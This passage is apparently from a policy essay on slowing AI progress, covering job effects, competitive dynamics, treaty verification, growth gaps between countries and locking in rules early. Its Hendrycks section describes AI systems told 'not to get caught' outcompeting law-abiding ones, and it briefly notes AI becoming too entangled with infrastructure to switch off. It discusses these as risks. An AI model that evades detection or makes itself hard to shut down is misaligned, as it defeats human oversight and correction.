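Pacing would help workers less than its name suggests, because it would slow research on better AI but not the use of existing models. Parrack assumes that companies keep deploying the AI they already have. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would ideally speed up its spread. They are also unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the costs. Under either plan, a call centre could still replace its staff with existing models. But slower research would delay full automation, and with it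 the loss of the last jobs that give people leverage.

Delay also leads to avoidable deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so if AI would otherwise have ended it, each year of delay would mean about that many more deaths. People who favour pacing have to believe that the time gained would reduce the risk of something worse.

### Whether competition makes these choices futile

All of these policies put those who adopt them at some disadvantage, so rivals can gain by not adopting them. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves and hand parts of their thinking to specialised programs. The minds that hand over the most might outcompete the rest, until the economy consists of efficient programs without conscious experience. In another scenario, minds that only work displace those that also spend time on friendship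 and jokes. Either outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. Bostrom argues that in some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent these outcomes, because any group that held back alone would dwindle.

Hendrycks applies similar reasoning to AI systems that companies choose and copy. He compares an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will generally perform better. If 1 percent of AI systems are of the second kind and their numbers grow 2 percent faster per generation, they will be in the majority after about 230 generations. That would take more than two centuries if companies replaced their systems every year, but less than five years if they did so every week.

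But people can influence which systems survive. If inspectors caught and deleted 3 percent of the law-breaking systems in each generation, that would more than cancel their 2 percent advantage and make them rarer. Hendrycks himself proposes both constraints on AI and institutions that reward cooperation. His argument shows that good intentions at one company aren't enough, but it is a much weaker case against enforced rules that cover every company.

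No government can enforce such rules on all the others. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an evolutionary future as one where competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farmland fed more people, so farming societies tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, without humanity deciding to.

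Assadi identifies three conditions that could each make a chosen future possible.

| Condition | How it could help | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| World government | It bans practices that give one side an advantage but that nobody wants | It becomes a tyranny with no outside rival |
| Strong coordination between states | States agree to give up the practice together | They cheat, or can't prove that they aren't cheating |
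| Strong defence | A country can ignore its competitors without being conquered | Technology may favour attackers |

People can sometimes coordinate without a world government. Fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one spot each day, and they policed the system themselves. Countries have also cooperated to phase out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A cap on AI research would be harder to verify than either, since a data centre can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

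Assadi mentions a proposal for countries to deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty. If cheating were worth $100 billion and inspectors had a 50 percent chance of catching it, the deposit would have to exceed $200 billion. Countries might also jointly build machines to enforce a treaty, if they could trust each other's engineers. The winner of a 2015 programming contest about nuclear inspections wrote innocent-looking code that let a country pass off a fake warhead as real.

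Assadi thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule out an evolutionary future. If the future can't be chosen when all three conditions fail, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that they all fail. Someone who gave each a 50 percent chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, would get

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 percent

To bring this below 1 percent, she would need to be about 79 percent confident in each condition, even assuming that the others had failed. Few people have good grounds for that much confidence. But the calculation assumes that competition always wins in the end. Assadi himself notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hurt their economies. Countries can evidently sustain some economically harmful choices for decades, though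 he warns that this freedom may not last.

### When slower growth is dangerous

Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One automates as fast as it can and grows at 12 percent a year, while the other reserves roles for people and grows at 10 percent.

| Year | Faster country, as a multiple of the start | Slower country, as a multiple of the start | Slower country's relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
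| 10 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 84% |
| 30 | 30 | 17 | 58% |
| 100 | 83,522 | 13,781 | 16% |

For the slower country's people, slower growth is mostly a delay. After 30 years they are 17 times as rich as when they started, and less than six years later they reach the level the faster country had at year 30. If they like having human judges and teachers, they might reasonably think the delay is worth it.

The gap becomes a threat if the faster country can use its wealth against the slower one. If the faster country spends 3 percent of its output on weapons, the slower one has to spend 5 percent to match it after 30 years and 18 percent after a century. How closely it needs to match that spending depends on the balance between attack and defence. Assadi points out that North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political influence, because of its nuclear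 weapons and artillery. If a reliable missile shield made such weapons useless, even a small economic lead could be decisive.

A country could also lose its companies, its skilled people or its say over international rules without losing a war. Small countries already live with this risk. Denmark, whose economy is a tiny fraction of America's, still runs its own schools and courts, but it depends on allies and on larger countries' restraint.

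A temporary delay does less damage than permanently slower growth. If two countries both grow at 12 percent a year but one starts two years late, the late starter stays at about 80 percent of the other's size. A temporary pause in AI research might therefore be safer than a permanent rule that slows every firm, unless the country that paused was behind when a lead mattered most.

A country that is already ahead in AI can slow down more safely. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses and China 0.5, or 17 times as much. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower American progress would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have less advanced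 models to copy or steal. This is good evidence that the United States could slow down somewhat now without undue risk. It gives China little reassurance about slowing down, since China is behind, and the American advantage would shrink if China learned to make enough advanced chips.

### What to settle while people are still needed

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had influence partly because their companies couldn't easily replace them. If AI takes over AI research, a similar letter will have much less influence. Soldiers can now refuse to work with robots that fire on protesters, and a government needs officials to run its tax system. Those soldiers and officials will also have much less influence if AI can replace them.

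It is urgent to settle rules that powerful organisations would resist later, such as binding votes for citizens and limits on automated police and armies. Restrictions on what AI systems can own are also easier to pass before those systems control much wealth. Hendrycks warns that AI systems could become so entangled with power grids and banks that people would hesitate to switch the AI off.

Some agreements may become easier with time, because new cryptographic methods might let a country prove it is obeying a treaty without revealing military secrets. Assadi discusses several such possibilities. Fist and colleagues propose preparing now by developing ways to verify agreements and giving the government more information about automated research. These steps would be useful even if nobody ever slowed AI down.

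Laws passed early can also be badly wrong. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone carrying a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878 but still required someone to walk in front until 1896, when it exempted light vehicles. Fist and colleagues worry that a backlash against AI could produce crude measures, such as broad bans on data centres, or a regulator that a few large companies could use against their rivals.

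Mistaken rules could last much longer if machines enforced them. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, and that people could reset them if their goals drifted. Such systems could preserve a constitution for a very long time, whether it was good or foolish. For example, an AI enforcing the Locomotive Act might still require a person to walk ahead of each car.

Governments could make some rules expire and others hard to remove. A requirement that a doctor approve every prescription could lapse after ten years unless parliament renewed it, since by then it might be causing deaths. A ban on police robots that fire on peaceful protesters should stay in force until voters repeal it, because if it lapsed after ten years, they might no longer have the power to restore it.
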